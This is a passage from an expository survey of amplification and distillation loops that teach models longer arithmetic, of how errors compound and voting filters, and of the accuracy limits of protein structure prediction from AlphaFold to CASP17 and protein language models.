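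Calling a calculator takes far less compute than reasoning. If the model needs 100 tokens to write the request and copy the result, multiplying two numbers this way takes about a hundredth of the compute needed for 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Nearly all of the compute used goes to running the language model, and the model can still copy a digit incorrectly or fail to notice that it needs the tool.

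### Whether a calculator counts

People disagree about whether a general system that calls a calculator has reached the ceiling. One reason to say it has is that the user asked for the product of two numbers and got the right answer. We don't say an accountant can't do sums just because she uses a spreadsheet. Recognising that a problem requires multiplication, and setting it up correctly, is a general ability that no calculator has. Hutter's theoretical program for all well-defined problems also works by finding a specialised method and running it.

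The case against crediting a general system with answers it gets from a calculator is that calculators reached the ceiling before language models existed. When the system multiplies by using a tool that people designed for multiplying, its success is not evidence that amplification and distillation could have brought it to the ceiling. Most tasks also have no equivalent of a calculator.

Whether the tool should count depends on the question. It counts if the question is whether to rely on such a system for arithmetic, and the affordable reading then holds easily. It doesn't count if the question is how far general learning can go on tasks that nobody has solved. A model that wrote its own multiplication program from single-digit operations would be better evidence on that second question, because the model would supply the method and the computer would only execute it. But school textbooks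 already teach long multiplication, so a task for which nobody has yet written down an exact procedure would be a better test.

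## Models that teach themselves longer sums

Most of the networks in the previous section learned from correct answers that a program supplied. The loop of amplification and distillation is supposed to work without such answers on hard problems, because the model trains on its own improved answers. Addition is a good test of this because researchers can withhold the answers to sums above a certain length and still measure exactly how well the model does on them.

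### From written steps to direct answers

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator*, Zhang and Parkes (2023) started with ByT5, a language model with 582 million parameters that reads text character by character. At first, it got only 4% of one-digit sums right, even after seeing ten solved examples.

The model then learned two skills from correct answers that a program supplied for sums of up to six digits. "Fast" addition gives the answer at once, while "slow" addition takes one step of the school method. In slow addition of 141 + 123, the model writes that 1 and 3 make 4, keeps 4 as the last digit of the answer, and leaves 14 + 12 as a smaller problem.

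After this training, the model took the slow step almost perfectly on seven-digit sums, although its fast answers to them were still poor. From this point on, all new training examples came from the model itself. The round for seven-digit sums went like this:

1. The model takes one slow step, which leaves a six-digit sum, and answers that fast. It takes another slow step, answers the five-digit sum that remains, and continues until it has five answers to the original problem.
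2. The most common of the five becomes its answer.
3. The model solves the same problem with the two numbers swapped. If the answers to *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* differ, the procedure discards both.
4. The model trains to give the surviving answers fast. It also trains on its own slow steps for seven-digit sums.
5. It moves on to eight digits once it gets at least 75% of fast problems and all the slow ones right, on a test with 128 of each.

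The first three steps are amplification and the fourth is distillation. The model got through 22 rounds, up to 28 digits, and failed at 29. Without any written steps, the last successful version got at least 98% of sums right at every length up to 29 digits. It had never been trained on 30-digit sums but got 88% of them right. It got 52% right at 32 digits and none at 35.

Zhang and Parkes blame accumulated errors for the failure, and suspect that a larger model or a stricter check would have got further. At 29 digits the model's fast answers were already far above the 75% pass mark, so they were probably not the immediate obstacle. The slow step had a much stricter test, which required correct answers to all 128 problems. A model that takes the step correctly 99% of the time would pass on only about 28% of tries, so even rare errors could have ended the run.

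Other runs also stopped at between 20 and 30 digits. A version with 300 million parameters needed correct answers for sums of up to eight digits before it could start teaching itself, and it reached 24 digits. A repeat run with the larger model, which began teaching itself after five digits, reached 21.

### One more digit per round

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) left out the written steps for addition. Their transformer had only 14 million parameters and no earlier training on text. They wrote the numbers backwards, so that 85513 + 68719 = 154232 became 31558 + 91786 = 232451. In this order, each digit of the answer depends only on two digits and a carry from the column before, whereas in the usual order the first digit can depend on a carry that starts at the far right.

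The procedure was simple:

1. The model trains for 10,000 steps on 2 million correct sums with numbers of 1 to 16 digits.
2. It answers 50,000 new sums of 17-digit numbers, and nobody checks the answers.
3. These sums join the training set, and the model trains for another 1,500 steps. Half of the examples it sees come from the newest batch.
4. The improved model answers 50,000 sums of 18-digit numbers, and so on.

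After more than 80 rounds, the model could add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

This version has no separate amplification step, because the model answers the new sums in the same way as the old ones. It works because a network that has learned to add numbers of up to *n* digits is often right on *n* + 1 digits too, and training on those answers extends its range a little further. After more rounds, the model was over 99% accurate on several lengths it had not yet trained on, so Lee and colleagues could add several lengths per round and finish much sooner. However, they chose those lengths by measuring accuracy on a test set, which requires the correct answers.

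Multiplication was harder, and the models had to write out partial products. Without them, the models could not handle even slightly longer numbers, so the loop could not start. The models first learned from correct examples with factors of up to five digits, and the researchers then lengthened one factor at a time by one digit. After seven rounds, the models got only 13.7% of six-by-six-digit products right.

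### How wrong answers multiply

Both teams call this kind of failure an error avalanche. A model that trains on some wrong answers makes more mistakes on sums of the next length, and those mistakes become training data for the following round.

A made-up example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a model trained on perfect answers gets 1% of the next, longer sums wrong, and each percentage point of wrong answers in the training data adds two points to the next round's error rate. The error rate is then 1% in the first round, 3% in the second, then 7%, 15%, 31% and 63%. If a filter removes three out of four wrong answers before training, each point of error adds only half a point in the next round, and the error rate levels off at about 2%. An imperfect filter can therefore stop errors from building up, provided it removes them faster than training multiplies them.

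Lee and colleagues observed several parts of this process. In reversed addition, a model's accuracy on the next length was usually lower than the accuracy of the answers it had just trained on. Models that started with less than 98% accuracy on 11-digit sums got worse when they trained on more of their own answers. Further rounds didn't correct old mistakes. After a model trained on its wrong answers to some sums, its accuracy on those sums fell over time.

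The kind of error matters as much as the number. In one test, Lee and colleagues replaced up to 80% of the answers at a new length with random numbers, and the model still learned to add well at that length. The model's own wrong answers did more harm than random ones, even when the share of correct answers was the same. A model's own mistakes often follow a pattern that it can learn, while random errors have none. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports something similar for language models that learn from rewards. Flipping 30% of the labels at random preserved the direction of learning, but flipping the same share according to one rule destroyed it.

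One of Lee and colleagues' filters removes answers that are too short, because the model's wrong answers often left out digits or whole steps. For addition in the usual digit order, they discarded any answer more than two characters shorter than the longest in its batch. A model that started from ten-digit sums collapsed within a few rounds without this filter, but with it the model continued for 60 rounds and was still over 98% accurate at 70 digits.

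For multiplication, Lee and colleagues also filtered answers by vote: they trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. Individual models got an average of 31% of five-by-six-digit products right, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. With both filters, the models were nearly perfect at six-by-six-digit multiplication by round 7 and at nine-by-nine by round 31.

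### When agreement is good evidence

A vote helps when the models make different mistakes. Suppose five models each predict a single digit and are right 70% of the time, and a model that errs is equally likely to give any of the nine wrong digits. As before, an answer enters the training data only if at least four models agree.

If the models err independently, the chance that at least four are right is

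5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.53

Each particular wrong digit has a chance of 1/30 from each model, so the chance that at least four models agree on the same wrong digit is

9 × [5 × (1/30)⁴ × (29/30) + (1/30)⁵] ≈ 0.00005

The filter discards almost half of the questions, but only about one in 10,000 of the answers it keeps is wrong.

Suppose instead that all five models omit the same carry on the same 30% of questions and get the rest right. Each model is still right 70% of the time, but all five now give the same answer to every question. The filter therefore keeps every answer, and 30% of the training answers are wrong. Adding more models with the same fault would not reduce that share.

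Real models usually fall somewhere in between. In Lee and colleagues' multiplication experiment, 6.7% of the answers that passed the vote were wrong. Independent errors would rarely match in four models, so the models probably made some of the same errors. Voting also worked less well when all five models trained on the same self-made answers instead of each making its own. Zhang and Parkes's method has a more obvious weakness, since its five answers all start from the same first slow step. If that step is wrong, all five answers are usually wrong too, and only the check with swapped numbers can detect the error.

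*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a formula for the cases in between, for questions with two possible answers. Each model errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and the scores of any two models have correlation ρ. If each model is right with probability α, the error rate of a majority vote among an unlimited number of models is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For models that are right 70% of the time, this gives an error rate of about 5% when ρ is 0.1, and 23% when ρ is 0.5. It reaches zero only when the errors are fully independent.

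When models share errors, a vote among them can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Taking several answers from one model has a similar problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with and without a reasoning mode. In all ten comparisons, two separate wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. Reasoning is a common form of amplification, so agreement is a less reliable check when the loop needs one.

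### What people supplied

The models in these experiments were given no correct answers to the longer problems, but they had a lot of other help. Their initial training used correct answers to shorter problems, generated by a program. Lee and colleagues supplied 2 million of these answers for addition and 5 million for multiplication, and kept them in the training data in every later round.

People also chose the order of the problems, and jumping straight from five-by-five-digit to six-by-six-digit multiplication worked badly. The number of digits is a good measure of difficulty for sums, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an equally clear measure for most real tasks in mathematics or language.

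The formats and filters also contain knowledge of arithmetic. Someone had to know that addition is easier from the right, that multiplication splits into partial products, that longer numbers have longer sums, and that swapping two numbers doesn't change their sum. This knowledge doesn't reveal the answer to any particular problem, but anyone who wanted to use the same loop to predict the shape of a protein, for example, would have to find substitutes for all of it.

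Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositional Self-Improvement* that the loop can fail even with this help. They applied Lee and colleagues' length filter and one-digit schedule to addition in the usual digit order, using models trained on correct sums of three to seven digits. The models learned to add nine-digit numbers in the first round and got no further in the next 15. Most of their answers to ten-digit sums were wrong but had the right number of digits, so they passed the filter. Lee and colleagues' successful run started from ten-digit sums and far more examples. Apparently the loop works only if the starting model can already handle slightly longer problems than those it was trained on, and Shin and colleagues note that this is hard to know in advance.

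Their alternative is closer to Christiano's original scheme, because it builds the answer to a long sum from the answers to shorter ones. To add 1133 and 2244, the model adds 11 + 22 and 33 + 44, and a program joins the results, 33 and 77, to make 3377. This method fails when the right-hand sum carries a digit into the left-hand one. For 1160 + 2245, the program joins 33 and 105 to make 33105, but the correct answer is 3405.

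When Shin and colleagues left such cases in, more than 80% of the training answers in the last round were wrong, and the final model got 11% of 23-digit sums right. When they filtered these cases out, the model got 80% right after eight rounds. Repeat runs from two other starting models reached at least 97% accuracy at every length.

The trained model could often carry from one block to the next, which the joining rule could not do. Splitting sums into blocks and joining the starting model's answers gives the right result for only 23% of sums with 8 to 23 digits, mostly those in which no carry crosses a join. The trained model got 94% of sums of this length right in a single pass. Shin and colleagues suggest that it learned about carries inside the blocks and applied this at other positions. The student therefore did much better than its teacher, although distillation usually aims only to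 lose as little as possible of what amplification gained.

This doesn't happen on every task. Shin and colleagues also trained models to find the longest run of one repeated symbol in a string. The rule for combining two shorter strings took the longer of their two runs, so it never produced a run that continued across the join. When such a run was at least three symbols longer than any run in either half, the trained model almost always got it wrong. When adding, a model could apply a familiar carry at a new position, but here it could not give an answer longer than any in its training data.

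### Does it work at every length?

Lee and colleagues say that their model progressed to 100-digit addition "without apparent saturation". This fairly describes the lengths they tested, but the ceiling for addition is 100% accuracy at every length, which is much harder to reach.

Errors compound as sums get longer. A model that gets 99% of 100-digit sums right would get only about 37% of 10,000-digit sums right if it made independent errors at the same rate per digit.

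Random tests can also miss the hardest cases, as they did for the Neural GPU. In 55555 + 44445, every column produces a carry that changes the next one. Chains that run the full length of a sum become exponentially rarer as the numbers get longer, so a random set of long sums contains almost none. Lee and colleagues therefore built a test with chains of up to 20 carries. The models they tested had started from ten-digit sums and taught themselves for ten rounds. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect with the digits reversed but fell to 80% on the longest chains with the digits in the usual order.

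Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, proved a guarantee for loops in which an outside verifier removes every wrong answer. Leaving out some smaller terms, if the model's accuracy is now *x*, then with high probability its accuracy after the next round is at least

1 − *k*/√*x*

The constant *k* is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions in each round. In an invented example where *k* is 0.1 and the model starts at 50% accuracy, the guaranteed accuracy rises to 86% after one round and levels off at about 89% after two. The early gains occur because more accurate models contribute more correct answers to the training data. With four times as many questions in each round, the guarantee levels off at about 95%, so halving the remaining gap takes about four times as much data. This is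 a limit on what the theorem guarantees, and an actual model may do better.

Some evidence suggests that progress can be much faster than one digit per round. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), a model taught itself the harder of two versions of an artificial reasoning task by doubling the length of the problems at each stage, from 5 steps to 10, 20 and 40. Skills learned on the harder version normally carry over less well to longer problems than skills learned on the easier version, possibly because the model's attention to the relevant text weakens as the text grows. After the self-training, the model was nearly perfect on problems of up to 160 steps, matching the results on the easier version.

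Even for addition, the loop takes a lot of compute. On the standard schedule, going from 16 to 100 digits takes 84 rounds, with 4.2 million self-made answers and 126,000 training steps, compared with 10,000 steps for the initial training. Reaching 1,000 digits at the same pace would take 984 rounds, and each sum would take more compute as the numbers grew. Zhang and Parkes also call their method highly inefficient in its use of compute. By contrast, Papazov and colleagues' grid agents learned to add far longer numbers from a few hundred records, because those records showed every action of a correct procedure.

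## Protein structure prediction: how close the best systems are to experiment

For protein structures, unlike sums, the ground truth comes from laboratory measurements. Once predictions become very accurate, it is hard to tell whether a remaining disagreement comes from the prediction or from the measurement.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. Most chains have a few hundred links, which biologists call residues. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Myoglobin, for example, stores oxygen in muscle. Its shape creates a pocket for an iron-containing molecule, which lets the iron pick up oxygen and release it again, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. Structure prediction means working out where the atoms are from the order of the amino acids alone.

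Reading that order is cheap, but measuring the shape is slow and expensive. Laboratories use three main methods. In X-ray crystallography, researchers work out the positions of atoms from how a crystal of the protein scatters X-rays. Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) combines many images of frozen molecules. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) detects magnetic signals from atoms, usually in solution. The main public archive, the Protein Data Bank, holds more than 240,000 measured structures.

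### A blind test every two years

Since 1994, teams have tested their methods in a biennial experiment called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Laboratories provide the sequences of proteins whose structures they have not yet made public, so nobody can train a model on the answers. The teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the measured structures. The 2024 round, CASP16, drew more than 128,000 submissions from 110 research groups, according to the organisers' overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025).

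The usual score for a single protein is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. It measures how closely the backbone of the predicted chain matches the measured one, using one carbon atom per residue. A program lays one structure over the other and calculates the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their measured positions. GDT_TS is the average of these four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring residues are about 3.8 Å apart.

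Here is the calculation for an invented chain of five residues:

| Residue | Distance from measured position | Within 1 Å | Within 2 Å | Within 4 Å | Within 8 Å |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 Å | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.8 Å | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1.5 Å | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | 3.0 Å | no | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | 6.5 Å | no | no | no | yes |
| Share | | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

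The score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 100)/4 = 70. In a real comparison, the program searches separately for the best way to overlay the structures at each distance.

Measurement errors lower the score just as prediction errors do. Suppose a prediction of this chain is exactly right, but the laboratory has misplaced one residue by 1.5 Å. Only 80% of the predicted residues then lie within 1 Å of their measured positions, so the prediction scores 95, which is the measured ceiling for this chain.

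GDT_TS also doesn't measure every improvement, so predictions can keep getting better after it has stopped rising. Moving a residue from 0.9 Å away to 0.1 Å away adds nothing to the score, and neither does placing the side chains (the parts of the amino acids that branch off the backbone) correctly.

### How AlphaFold 2 makes a prediction

The largest advance came in 2020 from AlphaFold 2, a program by Google DeepMind. It is a specialised system, because its designers built knowledge of proteins into both its inputs and its network. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. In outline, a prediction goes like this:

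1. A search program finds related proteins from other organisms and lines up their sequences, position by position. It can also retrieve measured structures of related proteins.
2. The network builds two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The other has an entry for every pair of positions and comes to represent how the two residues lie relative to each other.
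3. A stack of 48 blocks updates both tables repeatedly and passes information between them.
4. Another part of the network converts the tables into a three-dimensional structure by shifting and rotating each residue.
5. The network takes its own output as an additional input and repeats the process a few times. It also estimates how accurate its prediction is at each residue.

The related sequences contain clues about which residues touch. Suppose that residues 20 and 75 are neighbours in the folded protein and have opposite charges. A mutation that makes both negative would cause them to repel each other and might ruin the fold. Organisms that survive such a mutation often have a change in the other residue that restores the attraction. If the two positions change together across thousands of sequences, they are probably close in space. The network also combines such clues. If residue A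 is near B and B is near C, A cannot be far from C.

The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* puts AlphaFold 2's accuracy at almost 90%, compared with at most 60% for earlier systems, including the first AlphaFold. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the official report on single proteins in CASP16, points out that AlphaFold can predict the structures of a small fraction of natural proteins well without related sequences. It also seems to have learned some of the physics of folding.

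### Training on its own predictions

Jumper and colleagues first trained AlphaFold 2 on structures from the Protein Data Bank. Because it contains far fewer structures than there are known sequences, they then used the trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 varied sequences and kept the high-confidence parts. Finally, they trained the same design from scratch on a mixture of these predictions and measured structures.

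This is a form of distillation. The new network often received only part of the protein, or fewer related sequences than the first network had used, so it had to reach the first network's answer from less information and could not just repeat its calculation. The first network's confidence estimates served as the verifier.

Jumper and colleagues compared versions trained with and without this step and reported that it improved accuracy considerably. The gain came from a single round that also included measured structures, so it does not show that the model could have kept improving by training on its own predictions. In the addition experiments, repeated rounds sometimes compounded errors. A protein model could have the same problem if it were confident about a wrong shape, because no simple check, like swapping the two numbers in a sum, would expose the mistake.

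### The scores since 2020

CASP assessors divide some proteins into parts and score each part separately. For each whole protein or part scored, Kryshtafovych and colleagues took the best score from any group. The median of these best scores rose above 90 in 2020. It improved slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3, a newer design that can also model molecules other than proteins. When CASP (2026) announced the next round, it wrote that the 2024 results "suggest a performance plateau."

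The worst predictions continued to improve. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 had the same median score as a public server running AlphaFold 2, but scored more than 10 points higher on seven units. Yuan and colleagues divided the 2024 targets into 74 units and found that at least one group got the overall fold right for each.

The best scores also somewhat overstate accuracy in practice, because each comes from whichever group did best on that unit, and nobody could know which group that was until the measured structure was available. Using a stricter version of the score, Yuan and colleagues found that a typical group came within half a point of the best prediction on only about 20% of units. A biologist with one program can therefore expect slightly worse results than the published curve suggests.

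### Is measurement error the limit?

Kryshtafovych and colleagues say that predicted structures for most single proteins probably match experimental ones as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. If they are right, predictions for these proteins have reached the measurable ceiling, and further improvements to the models would not raise their scores.

There is some evidence that errors in the measured structures account for part of their disagreement with predictions. Yuan and colleagues found that predictions agreed better with structures measured at higher resolution, and worse with those that broke more of the known rules of chemistry. In CASP16, an assessor used a comparison of predictions with the raw cryo-EM data to suggest corrections to three of the measured structures. Parts of those predictions were apparently more accurate than the measured structures.

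But proteins that are hard to measure may also be hard to predict. Large, flexible proteins tend to give blurrier data, and a model could struggle with them for reasons unrelated to the measurement. The plateau could also reflect a limit shared by most successful groups, which used some version of AlphaFold trained on much the same public data. A different system might not have that limit.

A more direct test compares two measurements of the same protein. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) reports this comparison for high-resolution structures of proteins that had formed crystals with different internal arrangements. Two such structures typically differed by 0.6 Å, while an AlphaFold prediction typically differed from a measured structure by 1.0 Å. Both figures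 are medians of the root-mean-square distance, a kind of average that gives large differences extra weight.

The gap is larger than it looks from these numbers. If two measurements each differ from a protein's average structure by independent amounts, the distance between them is √2 times the distance of either from the average. A predictor that gave the average structure would therefore be about 0.6/√2, or 0.42 Å, from each measurement. On this simple model, AlphaFold's typical error was more than twice this minimum.

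A rough calculation converts these distances into GDT_TS. Assume that errors follow a bell curve with the same width in every direction:

| Root-mean-square distance | Residues within 1 Å | Residues within 2 Å | GDT_TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Å | 61% | 99% | about 90 |
| 0.6 Å | 96% | nearly 100% | about 99 |

Real errors are less evenly spread. Most of a chain may match closely while one loop is far off. If 90% of residues are off by 0.5 Å and the rest by 2.8 Å, the root-mean-square distance is still about 1.0 Å, but the score is 95. Either way, the ceiling for well-measured proteins seems to be in the high nineties, a few points above what AlphaFold typically achieved.

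The organisers could still be right. Terwilliger and colleagues tested only AlphaFold's predictions, on crystal structures, whereas CASP takes the best of many submissions, and nearly half of the CASP16 targets came from cryo-EM, often at lower resolution. The ceiling for those targets may well be lower. Terwilliger and colleagues' results do suggest that, for proteins measured very precisely, some of the remaining error came from AlphaFold itself and was therefore reducible.

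### Does computational hardness set a lower limit?

Another argument is that no computer could reach the ceiling, because protein folding is too hard to compute. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein cannot find its shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 residues could take three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take more than 10²⁷ years, yet many proteins fold in seconds or less.

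Computer scientists defined the difficulty precisely using simplified models, in which a chain bends on a grid and its units attract or repel one another. The problem is to find the arrangement with the lowest energy. Ron Unger and John Moult, a founder of CASP, proved that this problem is NP-hard for one such model (*Finding the lowest free energy conformation of a protein is an NP-hard problem*, 1993). A fast method that solved every case of an NP-hard problem would also give fast solutions to thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and logic. Nobody has found a fast method for these problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

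If so, no system can quickly find the lowest-energy shape of every possible chain. But this does not determine how hard the typical chain is, and natural proteins are far from typical. A protein that took years to fold would be useless to a cell, so evolution has favoured chains that fold quickly and reliably. Similarly, the no-free-lunch theorems average over immense numbers of problems that nobody needs to solve.

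Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is also a different task from predicting the shape a laboratory will measure. If a protein gets stuck in a shape with slightly higher energy, the laboratory measures that shape, and a correct prediction must match it. Unger and Moult themselves suggested that natural folding is not a search for the lowest possible energy. AlphaFold infers the shape largely from evolutionary evidence, without searching for the lowest energy, and it can score very well without getting every atom exactly right.

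Most groups mispredicted one CASP16 target, a fragment of a bird virus protein that contained one complete section and only part of the next. They predicted that the incomplete section would form a long, extended coil, as it probably does in the natural protein, but in the measured structure it folded back onto the complete section. Yuan and colleagues think that cutting the chain changed its shape and that current programs are insensitive to such cuts.

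A system trained on natural proteins may thus be much less reliable for chains that never evolved. The hardness proof could matter for predicting the shape of any possible chain, but it sets no known limit on predicting the shapes of natural ones.

### Large proteins and complexes

In CASP16, 21 of the 54 units in the organisers' overview had a best score below 90. Only three of these came from targets with fewer than 500 residues, and one of the three was an NMR structure, a type that has almost always scored lower in recent rounds. The organisers consider target size the most important cause of lower accuracy.

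Part of this effect comes from the score itself. A prediction might get both halves of a protein right but bend the joint between them two degrees too far. A residue 20 Å from the joint is then off by only 0.7 Å, but one 100 Å away is off by 3.5 Å and fails the two strictest tests. The same small mistake therefore lowers a large protein's score more. If the joint is flexible, the measured angle may also be one of several that the protein adopts.

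Predictions of complexes, in which several chains fit together, have clearer room for improvement. CASP scores these by the contacts between chains. If the measured structure has 50 such contacts, and a prediction also has 50, of which 40 are correct, it scores 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best predictions for the 40 complexes in CASP16 had median and average scores of about 0.8. Scores had risen greatly between 2020 and 2022, when groups began to use AlphaFold methods for complexes. They rose less in 2024, and some of that gain may have come from easier targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues have not measured the ceiling for complexes but think it is probably higher than 0.8.

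The structures of antibodies bound to their targets are especially difficult to predict. The proteins in an ordinary complex have often evolved together, so their sequences contain clues about where they touch, but an antibody and its target have no such shared history. In CASP16, even the best group on these complexes, which combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method, did poorly on three of the eight.

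For many CASP16 targets, the organisers also tested a simple form of amplification by giving every group about 8,000 predicted structures per target, produced by running AlphaFold many times with different settings. This helped some of the weaker groups but generally did not bring predictions closer to experiment. Extra predictions are of little use to a system that cannot identify the best one. Yuan and colleagues describe this selection as a persistent weakness of most groups, although the best methods chose fairly well among predictions of complexes.

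### RNA and the shortage of data

RNA is a chain molecule that carries genetic information and has many other functions in cells. Like proteins, RNA molecules fold into complicated shapes, but deep learning has been much less successful at predicting their structures. CASP16 had 42 RNA targets. When no measured structure of a related molecule was available as a template, almost all predictions were poor, and the best deep learning methods did no better than traditional ones.

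The predictions were usually right about the standard pairs, in which two building blocks of RNA match up as they do in the textbook double helix. They failed mostly on the irregular pairs that also help hold the molecule in shape. For one target, the closest prediction missed all six irregular pairs in the measured structure and added one that was not there.

RNA structures may be inherently harder to predict, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the predictions are worse mainly because there are far fewer measured structures to learn from. If so, most of the error is reducible, but reducing it would take a great deal of laboratory work.

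### When there is no single true structure

A protein's own sequence does not always determine its shape. For example, a loop may take its final position only when the protein attaches to another molecule. In CASP16, most groups correctly predicted the rigid parts of a protein from a bacterial defence system but misplaced the loop that touches its partner. The protein's own sequence may not contain enough information to place such a loop. Providing the partner's sequence as well raises the task's ceiling, because predictors can then try to model the two together.

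Other proteins move between several shapes. Measured structures may not show this, because a crystal holds the molecules still. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* notes that AI models also produce static images, which leave out the water, ions and constant motion inside a cell.

Suppose a protein spends half its time in shape A and half in shape B, and the two shapes score 60 out of 100 when compared with each other. A laboratory captures one of them, and nobody can know in advance which. A predictor that always answers A scores 100 half the time and 60 the other half, for an average of 80. If no intermediate shape does better, 80 is the highest average possible. The remaining 20 points are irreducible error only because the test allows a single structure as the answer.

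This may have affected the only NMR target in Yuan and colleagues' assessment. Many groups predicted a neat coil where the measured structure had a flexible loop. Yuan and colleagues suspect the coil might be a real alternative shape, but nobody has tested this.

A better test would require systems to predict all the shapes a protein takes and how often each occurs. CASP has begun to include such targets, but in 2024 it had few of them and the results were generally poor. Laboratories also have much less data on the full range of a protein's shapes than on single structures.

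### What 20,000 private structures added

Drug companies have measured thousands of structures to learn exactly how small molecules fit into proteins, but they keep most of them secret. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, only about 10,600 structures in the public Protein Data Bank contain an approved or experimental drug.

Apheris, a Berlin company, organised a project in which five drug companies trained a model together without sharing their data. They started from OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3. Each company trained a copy on its own computers and shared only the changes to the model's parameters, which Apheris's system combined. Together, the companies had more than 20,000 private structures, which roughly tripled the drug-related data available for training.

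The companies then tested the model on 1,056 private structures they had held back. Inc. Russia reports that the model made highly accurate predictions for more than half of them, compared with about 40% for Boltz-2, a competing open model, and about a third for the original OpenFold3. It also did better than versions trained on only one company's data.

If the failure rate fell from two thirds to one half when the relevant data tripled, and if a power law holds, halving the failure rate would take very roughly 14 times as much data. Two approximate points can't establish a power law, but 14 is close to the multiples of nine and ten that Hestness and colleagues' exponents imply for images and speech. A new protein structure, however, costs far more to obtain than a labelled photograph.

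These preliminary results have not been peer-reviewed, and outside researchers cannot freely test the model. The test structures also came from the same five companies as the training data, so the model may have benefited from seeing similar molecules, an advantage that public models did not have.

It is also unclear how much private data is necessary. Callaway (2026) reported in February on a strong new prediction tool from Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company. Gabriele Corso, a developer of Boltz-2, doubted that private data had been essential to the tool's performance and said that many improvements were still possible with public data.

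### The 2026 round

The organisers of CASP17 chose targets from the areas where deep learning still fails, including antibodies, RNA, drug-like molecules, proteins with several shapes, and large or unusual proteins. A lower average score would therefore not mean that the methods had got worse, and comparisons with earlier rounds need similar targets.

The teams met in Rome in November 2026. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, complexes and antibodies. The article's information came from the supercomputer centre, which was part of the winning team. It gives rankings but no scores, so it cannot show whether the plateau has ended.

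The team's system, EnsembleFold, gathers additional related sequences, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among the results. Like AlphaFold, it is a specialised system. General-purpose language models still have trouble predicting complete structures, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*.

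## Protein structure prediction by general-purpose models

AlphaFold 2 uses a network designed for proteins and a search for related sequences. Researchers have since tried methods with less built-in knowledge. Some trained language models on protein sequences, and others trained a standard transformer on structures. In late 2026, several groups asked coding agents (general language models that can write and run programs) to work on proteins without specialised biological models.

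### Language models for protein sequences

A protein language model learns from amino acid sequences much as other language models learn from text. In the most common kind of training, a program hides about 15% of the residues and the model guesses them from the rest. The training examples contain no information about shape, but to guess well, the model has to learn which positions tend to change together. AlphaFold 2 uses the same evidence to predict shape, and gets it from related sequences for every prediction. A language model can store some of this evidence in its parameters.

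The best-known family is ESM-2, which researchers at Meta released in 2022 in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. Meta's structure predictor, ESMFold, adds a second network that converts ESM-2's internal representation of a sequence into a three-dimensional structure. ESMFold doesn't search for related sequences, so it is much faster than AlphaFold 2, but less accurate on average. It is only partly general, because its designers built the second network specifically for proteins.

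*HyPLM Technical Report* (Lin, Zhou and Zhou, 2026) compares ESM-2 with newer models, including the ESMC family from the research organisation Biohub. One test used 887 protein chains that entered the Protein Data Bank after all the models had finished training. The score is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about a hidden amino acid. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely amino acids. Blind guessing among all 20 would score 20.

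| Model | Parameters | Perplexity on new chains |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 650 million | 4.91 |
| ESM-2 | 3 billion | 3.77 |
| ESM-2 | 15 billion | 3.19 |
| ESMC | 600 million | 4.39 |
| ESMC | 6 billion | 2.87 |

Larger models predict amino acids better, but the gains require much more compute. According to Hugging Face's *ESMC 6B*, the largest ESMC model took 2.37 × 10²³ operations to train, about 11 times as many as the 600-million-parameter version. Perplexity also has a minimum above 1, because several amino acids would often work equally well in the same position, and the rest of the sequence doesn't determine which one evolved there.

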